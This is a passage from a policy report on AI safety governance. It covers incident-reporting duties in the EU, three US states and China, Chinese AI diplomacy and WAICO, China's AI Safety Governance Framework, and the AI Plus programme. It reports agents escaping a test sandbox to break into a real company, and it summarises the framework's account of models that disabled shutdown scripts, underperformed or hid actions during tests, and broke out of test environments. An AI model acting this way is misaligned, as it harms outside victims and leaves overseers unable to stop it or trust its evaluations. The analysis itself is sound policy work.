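**European Union.** The Code gives signatories five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They must then provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer could try to rely on the research exemption, but this would be risky while the Commission disputes how far it extends. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the real breach under the AI Act. Separate cybersecurity rules may also apply. Organisations within their scope must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month (HSF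 Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*, 2026). These rules could also bind the company that was attacked.

In the three states, the developer might not have to report anything. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The definition covers a stolen model or a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed, and other harm only if it is catastrophic. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

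Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet parts of that last description. The agents got around their restrictions and submitted stolen answers, which could count as deception, although they may only have been using every available means to finish the task. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to establish, because a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than mass casualties.

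If the developer decided that the incident qualified, it would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services and 72 hours to tell the new office in New York. Illinois would also require a report within 72 hours, to its emergency management agency and its attorney general. California and New York require only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Even if it reported no incident, the developer would have to send California and New York summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

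If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the incident would have been reportable in all three states as a loss of control that caused a death. In California or New York, the developer would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if more patients were in imminent danger. In the EU, the Code's deadline is ten days for a death, but only two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

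Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law should give officials information before people are hurt. They want companies to report unexpected model behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even if no harm follows. Most of this would require new legislation, though New York's office can already ask for more information after an incident.

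## AI safety in Chinese diplomacy and conferences

Chinese leaders spoke about AI safety more prominently after January 2025. In a speech in July 2026, Xi gave his first known public warning about losing control of AI. But safety was a small part of what he and his colleagues told foreign audiences. They spent more time on access to AI for poorer countries, open-source software and complaints about American restrictions on technology.

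### Davos and Paris in early 2025

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. He compared AI to a car and said that nobody could step on the accelerator "if the braking system isn't under control", according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*. Ding was asking for precautions, but the comparison doesn't imply that AI should develop slowly, since good brakes let a driver go faster. Xi likewise wants AI to develop both quickly and steadily.

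Three weeks later, another vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, led the Chinese delegation to the Paris summit as Xi's special envoy. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the official delegation as low-key. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke more openly. On 10 February she shared a panel on the science of AI safety with Yoshua Bengio, and her university institute, Tsinghua CISS, later published a summary, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

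Fu said that most people see AI safety on two levels. One is the use of AI in areas such as finance and health care, where the Chinese government had already issued rules. The other is the development of the technology itself, where she said China paid close attention to foreign discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) and its scientists broadly agreed with foreign colleagues about safety. She added geopolitical interference as a third concern and blamed American efforts to block Chinese technology. She recalled that in 2019 she told Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that machines would be more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against one another.

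Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI. Fu thought openness helped people find and fix flaws, and she worried more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio agreed that open models make problems easier to find, but said bad actors could misuse them. The disagreement matters for severe risks because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Paris. The organisers added their names to a website two days before the summit without announcing it. Yet the two companies promised more about severe risks than any government did by signing the summit's closing statement.

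### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several Chinese research institutions used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association. When someone asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that this network had government support and was equivalent to other countries' institutes. She said China had chosen a network so that its many ministries, laboratories and companies could share knowledge and take part in international dialogue.

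The newsletter Geopolitechs disagreed that the two were equivalent. At its launch the association was a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The British and American institutes had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the association seemed unlikely to test any in the near future. Geopolitechs expected it mainly to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It also suggested that the arrangement might mean Beijing had not yet decided who should lead on AI safety. Fu's comparison is fair for diplomacy but was not true of testing in 2025.

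Paul Triolo, an American analyst who attended the Shanghai conferences of 2025 and 2026, later argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), he described the association as one part of a growing group of laboratories, universities and standards bodies with different specialities. He found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, technically the strongest of them, could demand access to another developer's model before release, and he did not describe the association as having that power either.

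Some Chinese experts in Paris worried that the network of safety institutes Washington had launched under Biden would set model-testing standards without China, and that China might then feel compelled to build its own system. Five months later, China proposed an international organisation of its own.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

Xi addressed AI risks at home on 25 April 2025, at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top group of about two dozen officials. According to the official summary, he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities, risks and challenges. He asked for better laws, ethical rules, and systems to monitor risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Much of the rest of the summary concerned research, self-reliance in chips and software, and the use of AI in industry.

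Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that outsiders see only summaries of these sessions. The April text is therefore good evidence of what the party wanted officials to hear but weaker evidence of how much time its leaders spent on severe risks.

### The Shanghai conference of July 2025

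Premier Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. He suggested making AI accessible to everyone, cooperating on innovation, and governing the technology jointly so that it benefits humanity (Geopolitechs, 2025). Li also warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, about an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. He then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would probably be based in Shanghai.

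The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The text, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Its thirteen points divide roughly as follows:

- **Growth and access.** Most of the plan concerns innovation, the use of AI in industry and public services, computing infrastructure, open-source communities, data supply, and help for countries with less capacity.
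- **Rules and institutions.** Other points deal with common technical standards, the UN's existing agreement on digital cooperation, and the participation of companies and researchers in governance. There is also a point on energy use and the environment.
- **Safety.** One point, the tenth, covers risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, data protection, and research to make AI easier to interpret.

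Several measures in the tenth point would help with severe risks. A shared warning system, for instance, could alert other governments that a model had begun to break into computer networks. But the plan has no deadlines or thresholds, and it does not name weapons assistance or loss of control. The American AI Action Plan, published three days earlier, is more specific about what could go wrong, though China's has more about international cooperation.

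### Xi's keynote in July 2026

Xi opened the next conference on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The full English text of his speech is in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

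| Part of the speech | Main subject | What Xi said about safety |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | Open source, sharing and industrial growth | Nothing |
| Second observation | Risk | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response should prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control" |
| Third observation | Cultural diversity | Humanity's common values should shape the values of AI |
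| Fourth observation | The UN, common standards and help for the Global South | Nothing specific |
| China's record | Economic growth, AI Plus and WAICO | China is improving its rules so that AI stays "safe, secure and controllable" |
| New pledges | 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, six regional cooperation centres, and weather warnings for 30 countries | Nothing on AI risks |
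| Closing | Wisdom and international consensus | Governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

About 160 of the roughly 1,300 words, or around one in eight, concern the safety of AI in any sense. Much of this could apply to fraud or forbidden content as well as to severe risks. In the second observation, Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security, which *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* takes as a reference to American export controls. This complaint takes up about a quarter of his main passage on risk.

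Specialists noticed the short closing line. "Loss of control" (失控) most plausibly refers to a system that its operators can no longer manage, whereas "controllable" can also mean that the state is in control. Arcesati knew of no earlier case of Xi applying the phrase to AI in particular, although Xi had raised the danger in January 2026 when discussing future technologies in general.

Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. Inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design, so Arcesati thought Xi might be worried about AI behaving unpredictably. She was not convinced that he meant alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The day before, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that used a wider idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power as people come to rely on AI.

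Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or list it among other subjects, she wrote, and Xi had also given it more attention at a science conference a few days before. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, because officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's were far behind.

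### What WAICO can and cannot do

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. Twelve of them are in Asia and ten in Africa, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries joined at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify it and that 38 countries were founding members by then, according to the financial news outlet Yicai.

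*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's summary mentions no power to inspect developers, test models or stop a release. In November the spokesman said China would now get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Alvin Wang Graylin, who also reported from the Shanghai conference, describes WAICO as a programme for infrastructure and skills.

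WAICO could still help with safety by training officials in countries that have no testing body of their own, spreading common methods for evaluating models, and giving members a way to warn one another about incidents. People in Shanghai told Graylin, without being asked, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. WAICO's members could contribute to such a standard, though the people he spoke to suggested a link with the UN.

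WAICO would have more trouble constraining the most capable models. It has no authority over American developers because the United States is not a member. China, which founded and hosts WAICO, is probably the only member with companies close to the frontier, so any limits on developers would fall almost entirely on Chinese firms. WAICO is therefore very different from the institution the Finland-Norway signatories had in mind, though the two ideas are not necessarily rivals. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists South Africa, whose president signed the Finland-Norway call, among WAICO's founding signatories.

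China's emphasis on access suits the governments it wants to recruit. The UN's first dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in early July 2026, drew more than 1,500 submissions. According to Graylin, most non-governmental groups put safety first, but governments gave priority to building capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and supported the idea that every country needs a say in AI. Graylin concludes that China probably intends WAICO to compete with Western-led institutions, but that most of WAICO's planned work would complement the UN's goals. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's forum that she would not believe the project was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joined.

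### The more cautious voice

*Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?*, published in New York magazine in August 2026, argues that China now presents itself as the more cautious AI power. More than a dozen participants in informal talks between Chinese and Western experts told its reporter that China's reputation for responsibility had grown faster after Trump returned to office. The AI scientist Stuart Russell remembered the Paris summit as "totally depressing" and more like a trade show, with almost no discussion of safety. The physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, reportedly said he "could have written" Xi's passage on safety.

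The comparison between the two presidents is fair. Xi told an international audience that governments must prevent loss of control, and two months later Trump called existential risk from AI a "hoax". Triolo called Xi's words "groundbreaking" and thought they showed that foreigners should take China's growing safety community seriously. Xi's words also matter because Chinese ministries look to the leader's speeches for guidance. Schaefer expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what developers may publish.

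The opposing case is that the passages on safety are brief, general and non-binding. In his speech, Xi did not say what would count as loss of control, who should test for it, or what a developer should do if a test went badly. China had already endorsed a more specific account of severe risks when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Graylin, writing in the same publication as Triolo, reported that contacts close to Chinese regulators used "safety" mainly to mean security and control of information. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to succeed in Beijing, and that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons had better prospects.

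State media also emphasize China's progress in AI ahead of safety. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the newspaper Global Times, begins with the size of a new Chinese model, China's AI patents and the spread of AI in factories. It turns to safety later, describing an evaluation that tested 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk science questions. This order fits the official view that China earns a leading role in governance by being good at AI.

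The objection counts against the stronger claim that China and the West traded places. China sounds more cautious than the White House, but it signed neither the Finland-Norway call nor the Paris Call, and both are more specific about testing than anything Xi said in Shanghai. The objection doesn't refute the magazine's narrower claim about China's image, because conference speeches by any country's leaders rarely create obligations.

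## AI safety rules and standards inside China

Chinese law has detailed rules on what AI models may say, how companies must label synthetic pictures and how they must treat children. It contains very little that would stop a company from training or releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Loss of control and other severe risks appear mostly in official guidance, which a company can disregard without breaking the law. But that guidance has become more specific every year since 2024, and regulators can use it to judge companies.

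### Binding rules

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng arranges Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The table follows roughly the same order.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main demands | Reach into severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI (2022–2023) | Binding | Register algorithms, test public services before launch, prevent unlawful content | Very little |
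| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Put visible and hidden labels on AI-generated material | None |
| Rules on AI companions (2026) | Binding | Offer separate modes for minors; step in when a user is in danger | None |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Binding | Have an ethics committee review projects before they proceed | Possible, depending on the reviewers |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | National law | Commits the state to support AI and supervise its risks | Indirect |
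| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidance | Detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by agents | Partial |
| National AI security standards and emergency response guidelines (2025) | Voluntary | Check services for known harms; classify and grade incidents | Very little |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Non-binding | Manage risks from development through to use | Direct |

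The Cyberspace Administration of China, which mainly deals with online information, led the work on most of the binding rules. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment urged Western readers to study the early rules instead of dismissing them. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without being covered. Leaving out internal use is a serious omission for frontier safety, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

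Public AI services have to pass tests before launch, and officials could in principle add tests for weapons assistance or hacking, but so far they have had other priorities. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks.

China's newest binding rules, issued by five agencies in April 2026, cover AI companions, which are chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Child protection became stricter, with a complete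 ban on virtual partners for minors. If regulators relaxed a duty to suicidal users because companies would have found it hard to meet, they may also hesitate to impose expensive duties on frontier developers.

The ethics review measures, which the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued the same month, come closest to a binding check on AI development itself. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A committee could in theory reject a project because the resulting model might escape control. Much will depend on risk assessment standards that two state-backed institutes are still developing. An institution may also choose its own outside reviewer, although the same service centre cannot carry out both reviews of a project.

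The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these regulations, but its new AI clause is addressed to the state. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the clause sets no detailed duties for companies and matters mainly as a statutory basis for later rules. AI Safety in China also concluded that the clause sets no detailed duties for developers. The higher fines in the same revision are for breaches of cybersecurity duties, so they do not strengthen the AI clause.

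### Agents, standards and emergency plans

Chinese officials have moved faster on AI agents. Early in 2026, the popular agent OpenClaw prompted several warnings from cybersecurity authorities. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, then published a report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are everyday, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. The committee also recommended limits on how much an agent may do alone and ways for people to intervene, which would help prevent loss of control.

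In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agencies want developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The agencies also named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. Western safety researchers want similar things from developers. But guidelines rank below regulations in China and usually carry no penalties of their own, and a developer can promise to get better at stopping an agent without proving that it can stop one.

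Outside testing is also optional. According to the same report, Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and include a role for outside bodies and security researchers in testing and auditing open models. They do not include Anthropic's proposal to put independent monitors inside companies.

Emergency planning has a similar gap. China's national emergency response plan has covered AI security since a revision in February 2025, but its duties fall mainly on officials. For companies, TC260 has issued emergency response guidelines that classify AI incidents and grade them by seriousness. AI Safety in China found that these guidelines barely mention frontier risks, so a company that followed them would be better prepared for a data leak than for a model that copied itself to an outside server.

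According to AI Safety in China, a central government white paper appears to be the first policy document at that level to warn explicitly about AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI, though Chinese government bodies have raised the nuclear and biological risks elsewhere. AI Safety in China also reported that in September 2026 the internet regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI's use in biology. None of the warnings requires developers to test their models for these risks.

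### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official treatment of severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies. TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into effect. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

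| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | The same danger, with a new principle of preventing loss of control | Reported cases of models that resist shutdown or hide abilities |
| Self-improvement | Not a separate concern | Intelligence might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap | Recursive self-improvement is already a visible trend |
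| Cyberattack | People use AI to attack more easily | Much the same | Agents may also begin attacks that nobody ordered |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | A separate category and an appendix on managing the risks |

In version 1.0, the committee raised the danger of AI seizing control from humans five months before the Paris summit, when Biden was still president. This timing counts against the idea that China suddenly took up the subject after the West dropped it. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) mentioned the passage the week version 1.0 was published.

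However, the passage described the scenario only as one that could not be ruled out, and most of the listed risks were more ordinary, such as flaws inside AI systems and harmful uses of them. A state-affiliated think tank later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance, according to AI Safety in China.

Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including AI "breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. Another expert, quoted by China Daily, presented the new version as a way to bring China closer to international norms such as trustworthy AI. The committee also rewrote its safety advice to cover every stage of an AI system's life, with more detailed technical recommendations for each (SESEC's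 *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

It is still unclear exactly what Chinese officials mean by loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI. The researchers said it could mean either that a machine no longer works according to its rules or its operators' wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. An industrial robot that malfunctions until someone unplugs it is out of control only in the first sense. Western writers on catastrophic risk mostly worry about the second.

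### Severe risks in version 3.0

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, because models can learn and optimise by themselves, and each improvement helps to produce the next. It asks whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. In 2024 the committee had described loss of control as something that might happen one day.

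A separate box deals with models that behave in ways nobody intended. Citing industry reports, the drafters describe three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish a task.
- Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
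- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes a system harder to control or interrupt, and its safety tests harder to trust. These are central concerns of frontier safety, and nothing in the box depends on politics or forbidden content. The third kind of behaviour closely resembles the incidents at American companies in the summer of 2026.

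In a second box, TC260 treats the same incidents as a cybersecurity problem. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. In a serious case, this could disrupt networks on a large scale without warning. Chen Yixin's essay, published a day earlier, had focused on hostile countries and organisations using AI for attacks. TC260 covers that danger as well as attacks that no human planned.

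The drafters also criticize both open and closed models. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit. Anyone can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy to fix a flaw. Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio had each made one of these two criticisms in Paris. The admission about open models matters because many of China's leading developers release their models openly.

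The general principles include a promise to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. This is one of the most direct references to catastrophe in a Chinese policy text, but it commits TC260 only to studying such norms. The drafters do not say in that passage which risks count as catastrophic or which countries should agree on the norms.

The same paragraph calls innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务) of AI governance. The document also says that development and security deserve equal weight, and that preventing risks is the starting point and the goal of the work. An official could therefore cite it either to approve a risky project or to block one. Later it calls for timely measures against risks to human survival, which would favour caution in an extreme case. For less extreme cases it recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies may try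 new products under supervision and correct their mistakes.

Another complaint is more about trade policy than frontier safety. The drafters accuse "individual countries", almost certainly meaning the United States, of using export controls to block the global supply chain for AI. They list this alongside technical dangers such as backdoors in chips and stolen model weights. A Chinese company that suddenly loses its supply of chips does have a real security problem in the broad sense of *anquan*. But lifting the controls would not make any model easier to stop, and would probably help Chinese companies build stronger ones.

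### How guidance shapes supervision

China's internet regulator prefers this kind of guidance to new legislation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The regulator can keep its influence over AI by having TC260 update the framework every year, which is much quicker than passing a law. The Carnegie Endowment saw version 2.0 as a possible preview of future standards and regulation.

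Guidance can also affect companies before any new standard appears. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use version 3.0 as a ruler to measure a company. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) includes parts of the interview in English. If an agent made by a Chinese company damaged a customer's computers, an official investigating the case could compare the company's precautions with the framework's and treat a large gap as evidence of carelessness, even if the company had broken no specific rule about agents. A company that needs the same official's approval for its next product has good reason to take the framework seriously.

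Companies are supposed to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to review them and carry out spot checks, as Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by state broadcasters. Li's academy helped write version 3.0 of the framework, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Industry associations are supposed to share information about incidents and write their own standards, some of which may later become national ones.

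Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. An official can't hold a company to a recommendation that nobody knows how to test. Content rules are easier to enforce, because a tester can ask a chatbot thousands of political questions and count the bad answers. Testing whether a model is hiding an ability is much harder, and the framework's box on deceptive models gives a reason to doubt the results.

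The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies that reject it must still comply with the AI Act. A Chinese developer that ignores the framework's advice on loss of control has no comparable legal duty. It may displease its regulator, which can harm a company in China, but neither the company nor the public can predict when that will happen.

### Reporting a serious incident

Chinese and Western law differ most clearly on incident reporting. Chinese law imposes at least two reporting duties. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, normally within four hours, or one hour if they operate critical infrastructure.

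If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into another company, as OpenAI's agents did, the victim would probably have to report a serious break-in within hours, sooner than the five days the EU's Code allows. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to report it, because the rules are written for organisations whose networks are damaged.

Suppose instead that the agent never reached another company, but disabled its shutdown script during an internal test, and staff stopped it by cutting the power. The 2023 rules would not apply, because the developer was not offering a service to the public. The cybersecurity rules would probably not apply either without serious harm to a network, and TC260's emergency guidelines are voluntary. The developer could therefore choose not to report the kind of event that version 3.0 describes as a warning sign.

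Western law also has gaps here, as the Hugging Face breach showed. But the EU and the three American states have a reporting duty specifically for dangerous behaviour by models, and China has no equivalent.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Chinese calls for international cooperation would be more credible if China passed binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53. That would be a modest target, since Chinese regulators already impose heavier duties on chatbots to control political content. It therefore seems more likely that China lacks such rules because its leaders have not yet decided that severe risks justify the burden on its developers than because its administration is weak.

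### The general AI law

A general AI law could supply these duties, but China has not passed one. Its legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans. Legal 500's guide notes that the government has published no official draft, and AI Safety in China read the plans as a sign that nobody was in a hurry.

Legal scholars have tried to fill the space with drafts of their own, which differ in how much power they would give the state:

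- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, led a model law with a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for developers of foundation models (large models on which others build products), and licences for high-risk activities.
- Scholars at Nanjing University published a much shorter "basic law" in April 2026. It would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and list activities that count as high-risk, but leave most details to later regulations.

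A third group, at Wen's university, has written a draft. The academy's draft would go further than any of the American state laws, because it would let officials refuse a licence. The Nanjing draft could lead to strict rules on frontier models or to none, depending on what ministries wrote afterwards.

Opponents answered in state media the same month with two articles arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that one would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. Many American critics of regulation make the same argument. The disagreement fits the assessment in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), where specialists thought that AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it.

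In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Xi's warning in a speech in Shanghai a month earlier may have encouraged this work. But Sun is a diplomat and was speaking to a foreign audience, and he did not announce a draft law or a date for one. Chinese experts were still producing draft laws of their own in October, according to AI Safety in China.

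## The AI Plus initiative and China's priority on development

China has no general AI law, but it has a detailed national programme, AI Plus, for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published it in August 2025. The programme's size and numerical targets are the best evidence that Chinese leaders still rank development first, which is one of the main objections to the claim that China and the West traded places on AI safety.

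### The opinions of August 2025

The State Council issued AI Plus as "opinions", a set of instructions to ministries and provincial governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The instructions cover six areas:

- **Science and technology:** research that relies on AI, and quicker conversion of results into products.
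- **Industry:** AI in factories, farms and services, and new companies built around AI from the start.
- **Consumption:** digital assistants, connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearable devices.
- **Livelihoods:** work, teaching, health care, and care and companionship for the old.
- **Governance:** city management, government paperwork, disaster response and policing.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source technology, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the UN.

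The State Council backed these aims with seven kinds of support: better models, more data, computing power, places to try out applications, open-source communities, training, and money and laws. Some instructions are specific. For example, universities should let students earn course credit for open-source work, and officials should tolerate failed trials.

Safety is the last of the fourteen numbered items in the AI Plus initiative. The State Council called for protection against opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms. It also wanted systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and an "inclusive and prudent" approach that supervises some uses more strictly than others. The emergency system could help with severe risks, but the listed dangers do not include weapons assistance or loss of control.

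*Anquan* also appears under governance, but in a different sense. The State Council wanted officials to use AI for workplace safety, policing and national security, which does not make AI itself safer.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, coordinates the programme. In her map of the bureaucracy, Channing Lee placed the commission among the bodies that favour speed.

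### What the targets measure

The AI Plus initiative's best-known targets are an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It also aims for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

In the Chinese text, the first two figures are both rates for "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications", though many readers could take them for the share of people or companies that use AI. Smart terminals are devices such as phones, cars and household robots with AI built in. The State Council did not specify how the rate is calculated. It could be the share of households that own such a device, the share of new devices that have AI features, or the share of companies that use agents. These would give very different results. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, people could bring the country close to the target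 just by replacing their old phones.

In 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies introduced national standards that define AI terminals, grade how intelligent they are and set methods for testing them. 赛迪研究院, a research institute under the ministry, called the standards important for building consensus in the industry. The standards should help officials decide which devices to count as AI terminals, but they do not define the total against which that count is measured.

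### Ministries and local governments

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) calls for full implementation of AI Plus, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Ministries have turned this into plans for their own sectors. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* gives 2027 targets for manufacturing, including three to five general-purpose models in extensive use, 1,000 industrial agents and 500 typical applications. Energy officials also have a plan, and the education ministry published one in April 2026.

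The industry ministry later issued two plans. In June 2026 it set a goal for communications networks to reach an early stage of "high-level autonomous intelligence" by 2028, as Xinhua reported in *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026). In October it announced that it wanted AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, along with 100 flagship agent applications. *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after a State Council meeting on AI Plus.

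Chongqing, a city in the south-west, is an example of how local governments apply the national targets. In December 2025 its government promised to pass 70 percent adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80 percent by 2027. Its longer plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national target of 90 percent by 2030. But the column for the 2025 level is blank, so people outside the government can't tell how far the city has to go.

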